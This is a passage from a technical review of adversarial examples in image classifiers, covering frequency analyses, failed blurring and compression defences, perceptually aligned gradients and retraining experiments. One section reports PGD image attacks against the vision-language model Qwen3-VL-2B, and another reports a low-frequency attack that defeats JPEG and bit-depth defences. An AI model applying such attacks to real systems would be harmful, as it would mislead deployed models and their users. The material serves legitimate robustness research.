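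Zhang and colleagues' results for defended models differ from those of Sharma and colleagues. Against an Inception-v3 adversarially trained on one-step attacks, the smooth version of the attack succeeded on 75% of images and the original on 95%. However, Zhang and colleagues tied the perturbation to the content of each image and allowed high frequencies in textured areas, while Sharma and colleagues removed those frequencies everywhere.

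*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that there is no established smoothness measure for adversarial perturbations, so researchers have no standard scale for comparing these results. The paper proposes a measure based on blurring, since blurring changes a smooth pattern less than a rough one. *SmoothFool* (2019) gives examples of extremely smooth perturbations that change the label a ResNet-18 assigns to an image, even on CIFAR-10, where standard models' perturbations are the most fine-grained.

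### Why blurring and compression fail as defences

A simple low-pass filter doesn't make a network safe, which suggests that the damage doesn't come only from high frequencies. Chen and colleagues applied such filters to images after an attack with a budget of 8/255. With a very narrow filter, standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did equally badly on attacked and clean images, because the filter removed too much of both. With wider filters, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero once the high frequencies returned. Vision transformers did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on attacked images than on clean ones, even with narrow filters.

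A filter removes part of the picture along with part of the perturbation, which makes this kind of test hard to interpret. Maiya and colleagues object that researchers cannot run the opposite test, because removing the low frequencies also removes much of what identifies the object. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they combined the low frequencies of the attacked image with the high frequencies of the original. If P is the low-pass filter, the combined image is

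P(x + δ) + (x − Px) = x + Pδ,

which is the intact photograph plus the low-frequency part of the perturbation. As they widened the filter, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell gradually from its normal level to its level under attack. So the damage built up across the spectrum, without a single cutoff above which all of it lay.

Chen and colleagues recommend focusing on middle and high frequencies when defending convolutional networks, and write that simply filtering them out can effectively reduce the vulnerability. Their experiment supports this only for an attacker who does not know about the filter. A perturbation already within the permitted band satisfies Pδ = δ, so it passes through the filter unchanged. Yin and colleagues made this objection in 2019, arguing that an attacker who searches the remaining frequencies should find errors easily, since the heat map shows errors at almost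 every frequency.

They applied the same reasoning to JPEG compression, which several researchers had proposed as a defence because it discards fine detail. Guo and colleagues had already tested this with an attack that uses only the model's answers and gradually shrinks a perturbation while keeping the answer wrong. The ordinary version of the attack made no progress against JPEG compression, but the low-frequency version reduced the average root-mean-square change to about 8/255 within 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version also overcame a defence that stores each colour value in three bits, and the attacker did not need to know which defence was in place in either case.

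Building the filter into the network does not help much either. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters than standard ones, so they smoothed a standard CIFAR-10 network's filters by mixing neighbouring weights. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of about 8/255 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. The adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack, so smooth filters account for little of its robustness.

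### Vision-language models

Recent work extends these tests to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions at a budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded 79.0% of the time when limited to low frequencies, 82.3% when limited to high frequencies, and 81.3% with no restriction. The low- and high-frequency results differ by only 13 questions, too few to show that either band is more effective for attacks.

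Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive across the spectrum. Their test with random noise supports this, but it also shows that the model's answers were fragile even without an attack. Random noise changed about half of the answers, whether it was confined to low frequencies, confined to high frequencies or spread over all of them. PGD, which searches for a harmful pattern, changed about 95% in every condition. Only a test with a smaller perturbation budget could show whether the model is weaker in one band than in the other, because PGD's success rate was so high in both.

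## What perturbations of robust models look like

A spectrum cannot show whether a perturbation depicts anything, so researchers also look at perturbations directly. The simplest to inspect is the input gradient, which PGD follows at every step. Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients as images for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. They only rescaled the values and, for the photographs, clipped the extremes. The gradients of standard models looked like noise, while those of robust models followed the edges of the object in the photograph.

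The gradient shows only where an attack starts. To see where it leads, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with budgets far above those used in training. For an ℓ2 budget, a typical step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ ], where g = ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y).

The ℓ2 attack scales the gradient to a fixed length α instead of taking its signs as the ℓ∞ attack does, so strong patterns in the gradient remain strong in the picture. To reach a chosen class, the attacker subtracts the gradient of the loss for that class, which raises that class's score.

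On Restricted ImageNet, Tsipras and colleagues trained robust models with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and made adversarial images with a budget of 40. As on CIFAR-10, the adversarial images for the robust models took on features of another class. Blending an original image with its adversarial version also gave a plausible sequence of images between the two classes.

### Generating, repairing and inverting images

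Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same procedure to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the photographs of a class, drew a random starting image from it, and ran 60 PGD steps towards the class. Randomly selected results showed recognisable animals and objects. Some of the resemblance comes from the starting image, which already has the typical colours and coarse layout of the class. They also turned photographs of one class into images of another, so the starting image did not supply the target class's colours and layout.

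They also used a robust classifier to repair images. They replaced a 60-by-60-pixel patch with the photograph's average colour, then adjusted the image to raise the score of the correct class while penalising changes outside the patch. The repaired photographs usually looked much like the originals. When they didn't, some were still plausible and others were plainly wrong.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the layer just before the output. Its activations, written R(x), are the network's representation of the image x. The experimenters took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for the change δ that minimises

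‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

With a robust network, the altered source image resembled the target, even when the source was random noise. A standard network's representations of the two images also became nearly identical, but the altered image often still looked like the source. The method also recovered photographs from classes absent from the training data, so the robust representation contains more information than is needed to distinguish the training classes.

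All three groups used ℓ2 budgets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column converts each whole-image budget into a root-mean-square change per colour value.

| Experiment | Training budget | Picture budget | Average change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22/255 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 26/255 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, generation, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 30 | 138/255 |
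| Santurkar and colleagues, generation, ImageNet | 3 | 40 | 26/255 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, change of class, Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 300 | 197/255 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, inversion, both ImageNet versions | 3 | 1,000 | no effective limit |

The distance between an all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels is √150,528, or about 388, so a budget of 1,000 allows any image at all. The training objective doesn't guarantee that following gradients will still produce recognisable images at 13 or 300 times the training budget, and Engstrom and colleagues remark on how far the effect extends.

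### Why the same steps give grain on a standard model

The difference lies in the models' gradients. Since a small perturbation raises the loss by approximately δ · g, the most an attacker can gain with an ℓ2 length of ε is ε‖g‖₂. Adversarial training with a small budget therefore approximately minimises

L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₂.

Helland and VanHoudnos derive this for a range of norms in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*. The first term places the boundaries between classes, and the second penalises a model whose loss changes quickly as the image changes.

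Standard training has only the first term, so it does not penalize a large gradient, and a standard model can respond strongly to any pattern that helps even slightly with the labels. The attack adds all these patterns at once, and their sum looks like grain. The model gives a wrong answer long before the picture has visibly changed, and in the large-budget pictures further steps mostly add more grain.

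Adversarial training leaves a network sensitive to a pattern only if that sensitivity lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Many weak patterns don't meet this condition, so an attacker has to use the stronger ones to which the network is still sensitive.

This explains why the grain fades but not why people recognise what is left. Engstrom and colleagues argue that people also ignore small perturbations, so training a network to ignore them pushes it towards the features that people use. The two sets of features probably overlap to some extent, but a pattern can survive small perturbations without defining the object. For example, Santurkar and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-robust classifier to tell horses from zebras. It appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and their attempt to use it to turn zebras into horses failed.

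### Randomised smoothing

Gradients that look to people like parts of the relevant class are known as perceptually aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether they arise without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average output over noisy copies of the image:

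f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ].

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. One can prove from these averages that the predicted class stays the same for every perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length. Ordinary robust accuracy cannot guarantee this. The method smooths the model's output as a function of the image, without blurring the image or averaging the gradient over neighbouring pixels.

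Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, which is half the full brightness range, and ran PGD towards chosen classes with an ℓ2 budget of 40. At each step they averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image. The smoothed network and an adversarially trained network both gave pictures with features of the chosen class, while a standard network gave noisy versions of the originals. With σ = 0.25 the features were scattered across the picture, and with σ = 1 they tended to form a single object. Images generated from scratch often lacked overall coherence. For example, one "solar dish" was several overlapping dishes.

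The effect therefore does not require adversarial training. The averaging may not be the only cause, because the underlying network had also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes a network less sensitive to fine detail. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports a related link, in 1-Lipschitz models, between robustness and explanations that match human reasoning. The output of these models can change by no more than the distance the input moves.

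The model doesn't have to be very robust either. The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues inverted classified 57.9% of clean images correctly, and 35.2% under a 20-step attack with the perturbation budget used in training. The strongest models in *VanillaBench* and in the tests by Reznik and colleagues score above 60% under attack, although the attacks differ. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small budget to stay accurate on clean images, and it still supports image synthesis. More robustness may even make the gradients less aligned with human perception. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), alignment peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines.

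### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained classifiers on unperturbed images only, but added a term that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

L(θ, x, y) + λ Σ_c [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_c(x), d_c(x) ) ].

The sum runs over all classes, where f_c is the score of class c, d_c(x) is the direction in which the image should change to look more like that class, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The cosine compares directions and ignores lengths, so the term does not simply shrink the gradients.

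Nobody knows the correct directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the current image towards another image: one fixed training image for each class, the average image of the class, or the most similar image from a sample of that class. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, either as an image of a given class or as an image in general. Subtracting the general direction from the direction for the given class leaves the part specific to that class.

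They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a strong standard test that runs several attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. One of the attacks uses no gradients, which matters because a model trained to have particular gradients might seem robust only because those gradients mislead gradient-based attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, budget 8/255 |
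|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned with the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned with a similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned with the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training for aligned gradients gave substantial robustness, though less than adversarial training gave against the attack used in that training. Raising λ made the pictures more recognisable and increased robust accuracy. At twice the ℓ2 budget, the diffusion-aligned model scored 30.4% and the ℓ2 adversarially trained model scored 18.8%.

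The new method did much better than adversarial training in two other cases. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-aligned model scored 66.0% under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the scores were 61.0% and 43.0%. But alignment also raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%, so the gain isn't purely in robustness. Ganz and colleagues suggest that alignment keeps a very flexible network from overfitting a small dataset.

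The result for one image per class is a reason to use the word "meaningful" cautiously. Suppose the gradient of a class score pointed towards the same image r from every starting point. The score would then depend only on the distance ‖x − r‖, which a perturbation of length ε can change by at most ε, whether it is smooth or grainy. Such a model would be hard to fool with fine-grained perturbations, but it would score each class only by comparing the input with one image, pixel by pixel. Real networks only approximate this, but it shows how an aligned gradient can make a model robust even if the model has learned little about the object.

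### Smooth patterns and meaningful ones

All four substitutes come from natural images or from a model of them, so they are likely to contain some of the smoothness of photographs as well as information about the class. A simple way to separate smoothness from class information would be to blur a standard model's gradient and see whether an object appears. Blurring weakens the fine waves without moving the crests of the remaining ones, so it can uncover an object only if the gradient's low frequencies already contain one.

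Low-frequency attacks in effect filter the perturbation as they build it, and their results suggest that filtered perturbations usually don't change what a picture shows. Sharma and colleagues made smooth perturbations at a budget of 16/255, which were visible but left the content of the picture the same. That budget is a little smaller than the average change of 26/255 allowed in the ImageNet pictures above.

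Feature visualisation, which searches for an image that strongly activates one unit of a network, gives further evidence. The search starts from noise or a photograph. On a standard network, without added constraints, it usually gives an image that looks meaningless or much like the starting point. Practitioners therefore add constraints that make the image smoother or more natural-looking. For example, they shift and rotate the image slightly at random during the search, so that it builds up only patterns that still activate the unit after these movements.

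Imposing smoothness makes a pattern more pleasant to look at but does not necessarily give it a recognisable subject. Engstrom and colleagues compared pictures produced for units in the last layer before the output. A search with random shifts and rotations gave better-looking pictures on a standard VGG16 than the plain search did on standard networks, but they were still much harder to identify than a robust network's unprocessed pictures. Earlier visualisations of GoogLeNet, another standard network, used stronger constraints and were attractive, but the units still did not correspond to clear concepts. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that such constraints make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the person who chose the constraints.

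Meaningful changes can also contain fine detail. Santurkar and colleagues enlarged low-resolution photographs, then used a robust classifier's gradients to raise the score of the correct class. The results were sharper than those of ordinary interpolation, especially in the parts that identified the object, so the gradients could not have been only smooth.

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* by altering the test images. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with and without single-step attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005. Visualisations of the adversarially trained networks' layers showed larger structures and less fine texture. As the test images were blurred more, both kinds of network lost accuracy, and the standard ones remained more accurate. If the adversarially trained networks simply relied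 on low frequencies, blurring should have hurt them less than the standard ones.

After repeated median filtering, however, the adversarially trained networks did better than the standard ones. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes weak edges and texture but keeps strong edges sharp. The adversarially trained networks also did better when the experimenters replaced the texture of each image and kept its outlines, although both ResNet-50 scores were low, at 11.1% for the adversarially trained network and 6.9% for the standard one. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports the same advantage on silhouettes and retextured images. Strong outlines contain both high and low frequencies, so it is more accurate to say that these networks use large structures than that they use low frequencies. They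 also rely on colour, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 23.3% on images with reversed colours and the standard one scored 32.4%.

Standard models can respond to meaningful changes as well. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest change that altered a standard classifier's answer, using a generative network to keep the pictures realistic. When they measured the size of a change by the features of robust networks, the search produced visible, meaningful changes. When size was measured by pixels or by a standard network's features, similar searches tended to produce adversarial examples, some of which still looked like natural images. So a standard model's answer can depend on recognisable features, but the smallest pixel change that alters the answer rarely changes those features.

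### Judging the pictures

Most of this evidence depends on someone looking at a picture and finding it meaningful. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust models' alignment with people rested mostly on visualisations and had not yet been studied in depth. In 2023, Ganz et al. still judged alignment by eye and wrote that no quantitative measure existed. Santurkar et al., Engstrom et al. and Kaur et al. all showed randomly chosen examples, so selection is less of a concern. But the viewers usually knew which model had made each picture and which class it was supposed to show, so controlled experiments with human observers are a better test.

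Scoring images with a network creates other problems. The ImageNet pictures generated by Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception score of 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is high when a standard network confidently assigns the pictures to a wide range of classes. But on the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute their high Inception score to their pictures being, in effect, adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too.

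The recognition rate for the same images can also depend on which network evaluates them. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, reconstructed faces from classifiers trained to identify people. For one adversarially trained classifier, a standard network recognised the intended person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a second adversarially trained network did so in 90.1%. The standard network may not detect some visible facial structure, and the second network's higher rate may reflect features it shares with the classifier.

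The large budgets limit what the pictures can show about ordinary attacks. Helland and VanHoudnos perturbed a CIFAR-10 image of a bird towards the class "ship" at increasing budgets, and with a robust model the ship emerged only gradually. An ℓ2 budget of 3 on ImageNet allows an average change of only 2/255, too little to draw a new object over a photograph. For a single small ℓ2 step, the perturbation is the scaled gradient. Magnified, it would mostly trace the edges of the object already in the picture, with little sign of the target class.

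## Retraining experiments: whether noise-like perturbations carry class information

The noise-like perturbations that fool a standard model mean nothing to people, but they might still contain class information that a network can use. To test this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained new networks on images in which the perturbation was the only reliable clue to the label. When tested on ordinary photographs, these networks did far better than chance.

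### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Their definitions are for two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some ρ > 0

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some γ > 0

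E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this second condition even for γ = 0, meaning perturbations within the budget can reverse its average correlation with the label.

For a linear feature f(x) = w · x + b, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε lowers y · f(x) by ε‖w‖₂, so a correlation of ρ becomes ρ − ε‖w‖₂. With ρ = 0.3, ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the correlation falls to −0.2, and the feature now points to the wrong class on average. The definitions do not depend on spatial frequency or appearance, so a feature that responds to a smooth pattern is also non-robust if ε‖w‖₂ exceeds ρ.

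### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 PGD steps towards it, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or an average change of about 2.3/255 per colour value. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "frog" became a training example of a frog. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

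They chose the target class in two ways. In the random version, each image got a random target. In the fixed version, the target was always the next class on the list, so all dogs became "frog" and all frogs became "horse". They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 3.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
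| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Fixed relabelling gives lower scores than random relabelling but is the stricter test. Under random relabelling, an image's visible content is unrelated to its new label, so even a very faint strengthening of a robust feature of the target class could help the new network. Under fixed relabelling, the visible content perfectly predicts the new label, which is wrong for the object shown. A network could fit this training set by learning what dogs look like and labelling them as frogs. It would then do the same on the test set and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The CIFAR-10 network's predictions instead matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from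 the objects in the pictures.

When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust model, the results reversed. The network trained with fixed relabelling scored 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones. A budget of 0.5 rarely changes a robust model's answer, so these perturbations contained too little class information to outweigh the visible objects. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks scored 55% after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling.

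The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed version of the dataset. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples. If two networks rely on the same non-robust features, a perturbation that alters those features will affect both.

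### A dataset of robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They applied the inversion method from the previous section to a robust network, changing an unrelated training image until the network represented it much like a chosen image x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, only features that the robust network used should remain predictive. They then trained on the new images without adversarial attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, using a standard network.

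| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone therefore gave the network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt the dataset in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured only 18.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The result also depended on routine choices such as randomly cropping and flipping the training images, without which robust accuracy was 8.2%.

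### Leakage and distillation

In the random version, the new network might learn from faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with ten linear features that are provably robust. A linear classifier that saw only these features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random version, and 6.8% after training on the fixed version. Robust features therefore explain part of the random result, and nonlinear ones might explain more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leakage is a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. The fixed version shows no sign of leakage, and *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives avoiding leakage as one of the main reasons for designing it.

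Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network is copying the old one. The old network determines the perturbations, so the relabelled images might transmit its behaviour, as in distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher's answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it is copying features, they argue, that is their own hypothesis, because those features would help on new photographs only if they predicted the labels. This reply seems right that predictive features exist, but it leaves open how much of their form comes from the photographs and how much from the network that found them.

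### Perturbations without class information

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but teach others almost nothing. To push an image x with label y towards class t, the attacker minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term makes the attacked network f predict t. The second keeps ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, predicting the correct class, which steers the search away from patterns that all the networks associate with t. The perturbations still fooled f on about 99% of images. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and with the new attack.

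| Attack and budget | Also fools a newly trained network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| New attack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2, 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| New attack, ℓ2, 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the new attack, the retrained network learned to assign the visible objects their wrong labels, and the perturbations had almost no effect. So a small change can fool a classifier without containing anything useful for classifying photographs. Even with PGD at the ℓ∞ budget, the retrained network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones, so the perturbations carried some class information but had less influence than the visible objects.

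Nakkiran also gives an example of vulnerability in data that has no natural weak direction. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the weakness came from overfitting.

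Ilyas and colleagues accept both examples. They claim that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that fixing other faults in the models won't remove this cause. They also point out that perturbations that did not transfer to other networks were useless for training, as their account of transfer predicts.

Nakkiran's objection that every dataset has non-robust features under the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that gives the same values on every natural image but changes sharply just beside them. The existence of non-robust features therefore gives no information about the data. The retraining results are more informative because they show that networks find such features in practice and that other networks can learn them.

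### Other training objectives

Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching internal representations, as in the companion experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on these versions with four objectives. One was ordinary classification, and the other three use no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches, and in diffusion, it removes noise. They put a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on ordinary images.

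Training on the robust images preserved at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every objective, while training on the non-robust images preserved only 31% under the worst objective. On TinyImageNet, the non-robust images gave 65% of the normal accuracy with ordinary classification, but only 14% with diffusion and 7% with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained to classify, but poorly between training objectives. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

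The comparison between the two kinds of image was uneven, however, because the procedure could change the robust images without limit but the non-robust ones by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. Each non-robust image was therefore almost entirely an unrelated photograph. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern when the photograph accounts for nearly everything the network has to reconstruct or compare.

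This cannot be the whole explanation, because contrastive learning can pick up faint patterns. When Li, Wang and colleagues made the perturbations with a contrastive network instead, contrastive learning reached 41.8% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary classification only 22.2%. Different objectives do seem to produce different non-robust features. This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it, because Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature only as one that correlates with the label.

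### A perturbation as a sum of training images

Later theory explains how a perturbation can contain class information at all. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to almost zero. After long training, the network's answer to a new image z is the sign of

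Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where the xₙ are the training images, the yₙ are their labels and the λₙ are positive weights. The gradient of this sum with respect to z is Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ, whatever the image. A perturbation of length ε towards the label t is therefore

η = ε · t · Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖.

The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. When a second network trains on x + η with the label t, the two factors of t multiply to 1, so the perturbations on all the images push the new network the same way, towards the first network's answers. The photographs have random labels, so their contributions tend to cancel. For a typical test image, the perturbations' effect relative to that of the photographs grows roughly as the square root of the number of training images.

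The proof requires a budget that is unrealistically small for a large training set. A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops this limit and the assumption of orthogonality, but requires very wide networks whose parameters barely change during training. It proves that the original and retrained networks agree on a test image if simplified versions of both give the same answer by a large enough margin. The theorem does not show how often real images meet this condition.

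The two proofs account for the class information in a perturbation, but not for why it looks like grain. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, and a sum of many photographs with similar weights would normally have a similar spectrum. But the measured perturbations of standard CIFAR-10 networks have a nearly flat spectrum, so these networks must combine their training images in a way that suppresses the low-frequency content.

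Kumano and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment on CIFAR-10 with a different network, a WideResNet. With ℓ2-bounded perturbations, it scored 77.1% after random relabelling and 42.8% after fixed relabelling. With perturbations that changed only a few pixels, it scored 54.9% and 16.8%. When they added the perturbations to pure noise instead of photographs, the retrained CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing at classifying photographs, although networks retrained the same way for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing scored about 26% to 33%.

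### Links to visible features

Non-robust features might be quirks of a dataset, unconnected to the objects in it, or they might be small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained classifiers on one dataset from Ilyas and colleagues and tested them on another. The training set contained relabelled images, where only non-robust features should help, and the test set contained images rebuilt from a robust network's representation, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the classifiers should do no better than guessing.

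After random relabelling, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored between 21% and 23% on images from robust networks. Fixed relabelling is a stricter test because robust features mislead the classifier, and there it scored between 11% and 14%, only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the classifier scored 22% to 24% after fixed relabelling and guessing gives 11%. At least some non-robust features therefore respond to the same patterns as robust ones. Consistent with this overlap, Springer and colleagues also found that robust networks are better than standard ones at producing adversarial examples that fool other networks.

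Their fixed-relabelling classifier scored 21.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, about half what Ilyas and colleagues reported for the same architecture. The basic result replicates, but the size of the effect varies considerably with the details of training and attack.

Visible structure also appears when a single perturbation has to work on many images. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used PGD to find single patterns that each push most images towards a chosen class, on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. When magnified, the patterns contained dog and cat heads, birds and outlines of cars. To find out which parts fooled the network, they cut 64 random 80-by-80-pixel patches from a pattern and tested each one separately. The most effective patches were also the most recognisable. The patterns kept some of their effect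 when shifted sideways or upwards, while ordinary perturbations did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

A network learned much less from these more recognisable patterns than from ordinary perturbations. In the random relabelling experiment, a ResNet-18 scored 23.2% when trained on universal perturbations and 74.5% when trained on ordinary ones. Park and colleagues then varied the number of images that each perturbation had to fool.

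| Images per perturbation | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

A perturbation made for a single image can use faint patterns that matter only in the context of that image, and across a training set these patterns add up to a lot of information. A universal perturbation cannot use them, so the patterns that people recognise are only part of what networks can learn from. Universal perturbations are also less varied, so a new network may more easily memorise them without learning anything general.

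The frog shape in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* emerged from averaging perturbations over networks, which has a similar effect to averaging over images. If each perturbation is a shared pattern plus independent noise, averaging N of them leaves the pattern unchanged and divides the noise by √N, so 100 networks would make the pattern ten times clearer. The averages show what the networks' perturbations have in common, and Nakkiran's attack works by removing this shared part.

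### Which frequencies carry the signal

The retraining design does not restrict the spatial frequencies that a perturbation may use. PGD could produce any pattern within its size limit, so the new networks could have learned from coarse patterns, fine ones or both. The high accuracy of networks on high-pass-filtered photographs shows that fine detail can carry class information, but not that the class information in PGD perturbations is in fine detail.

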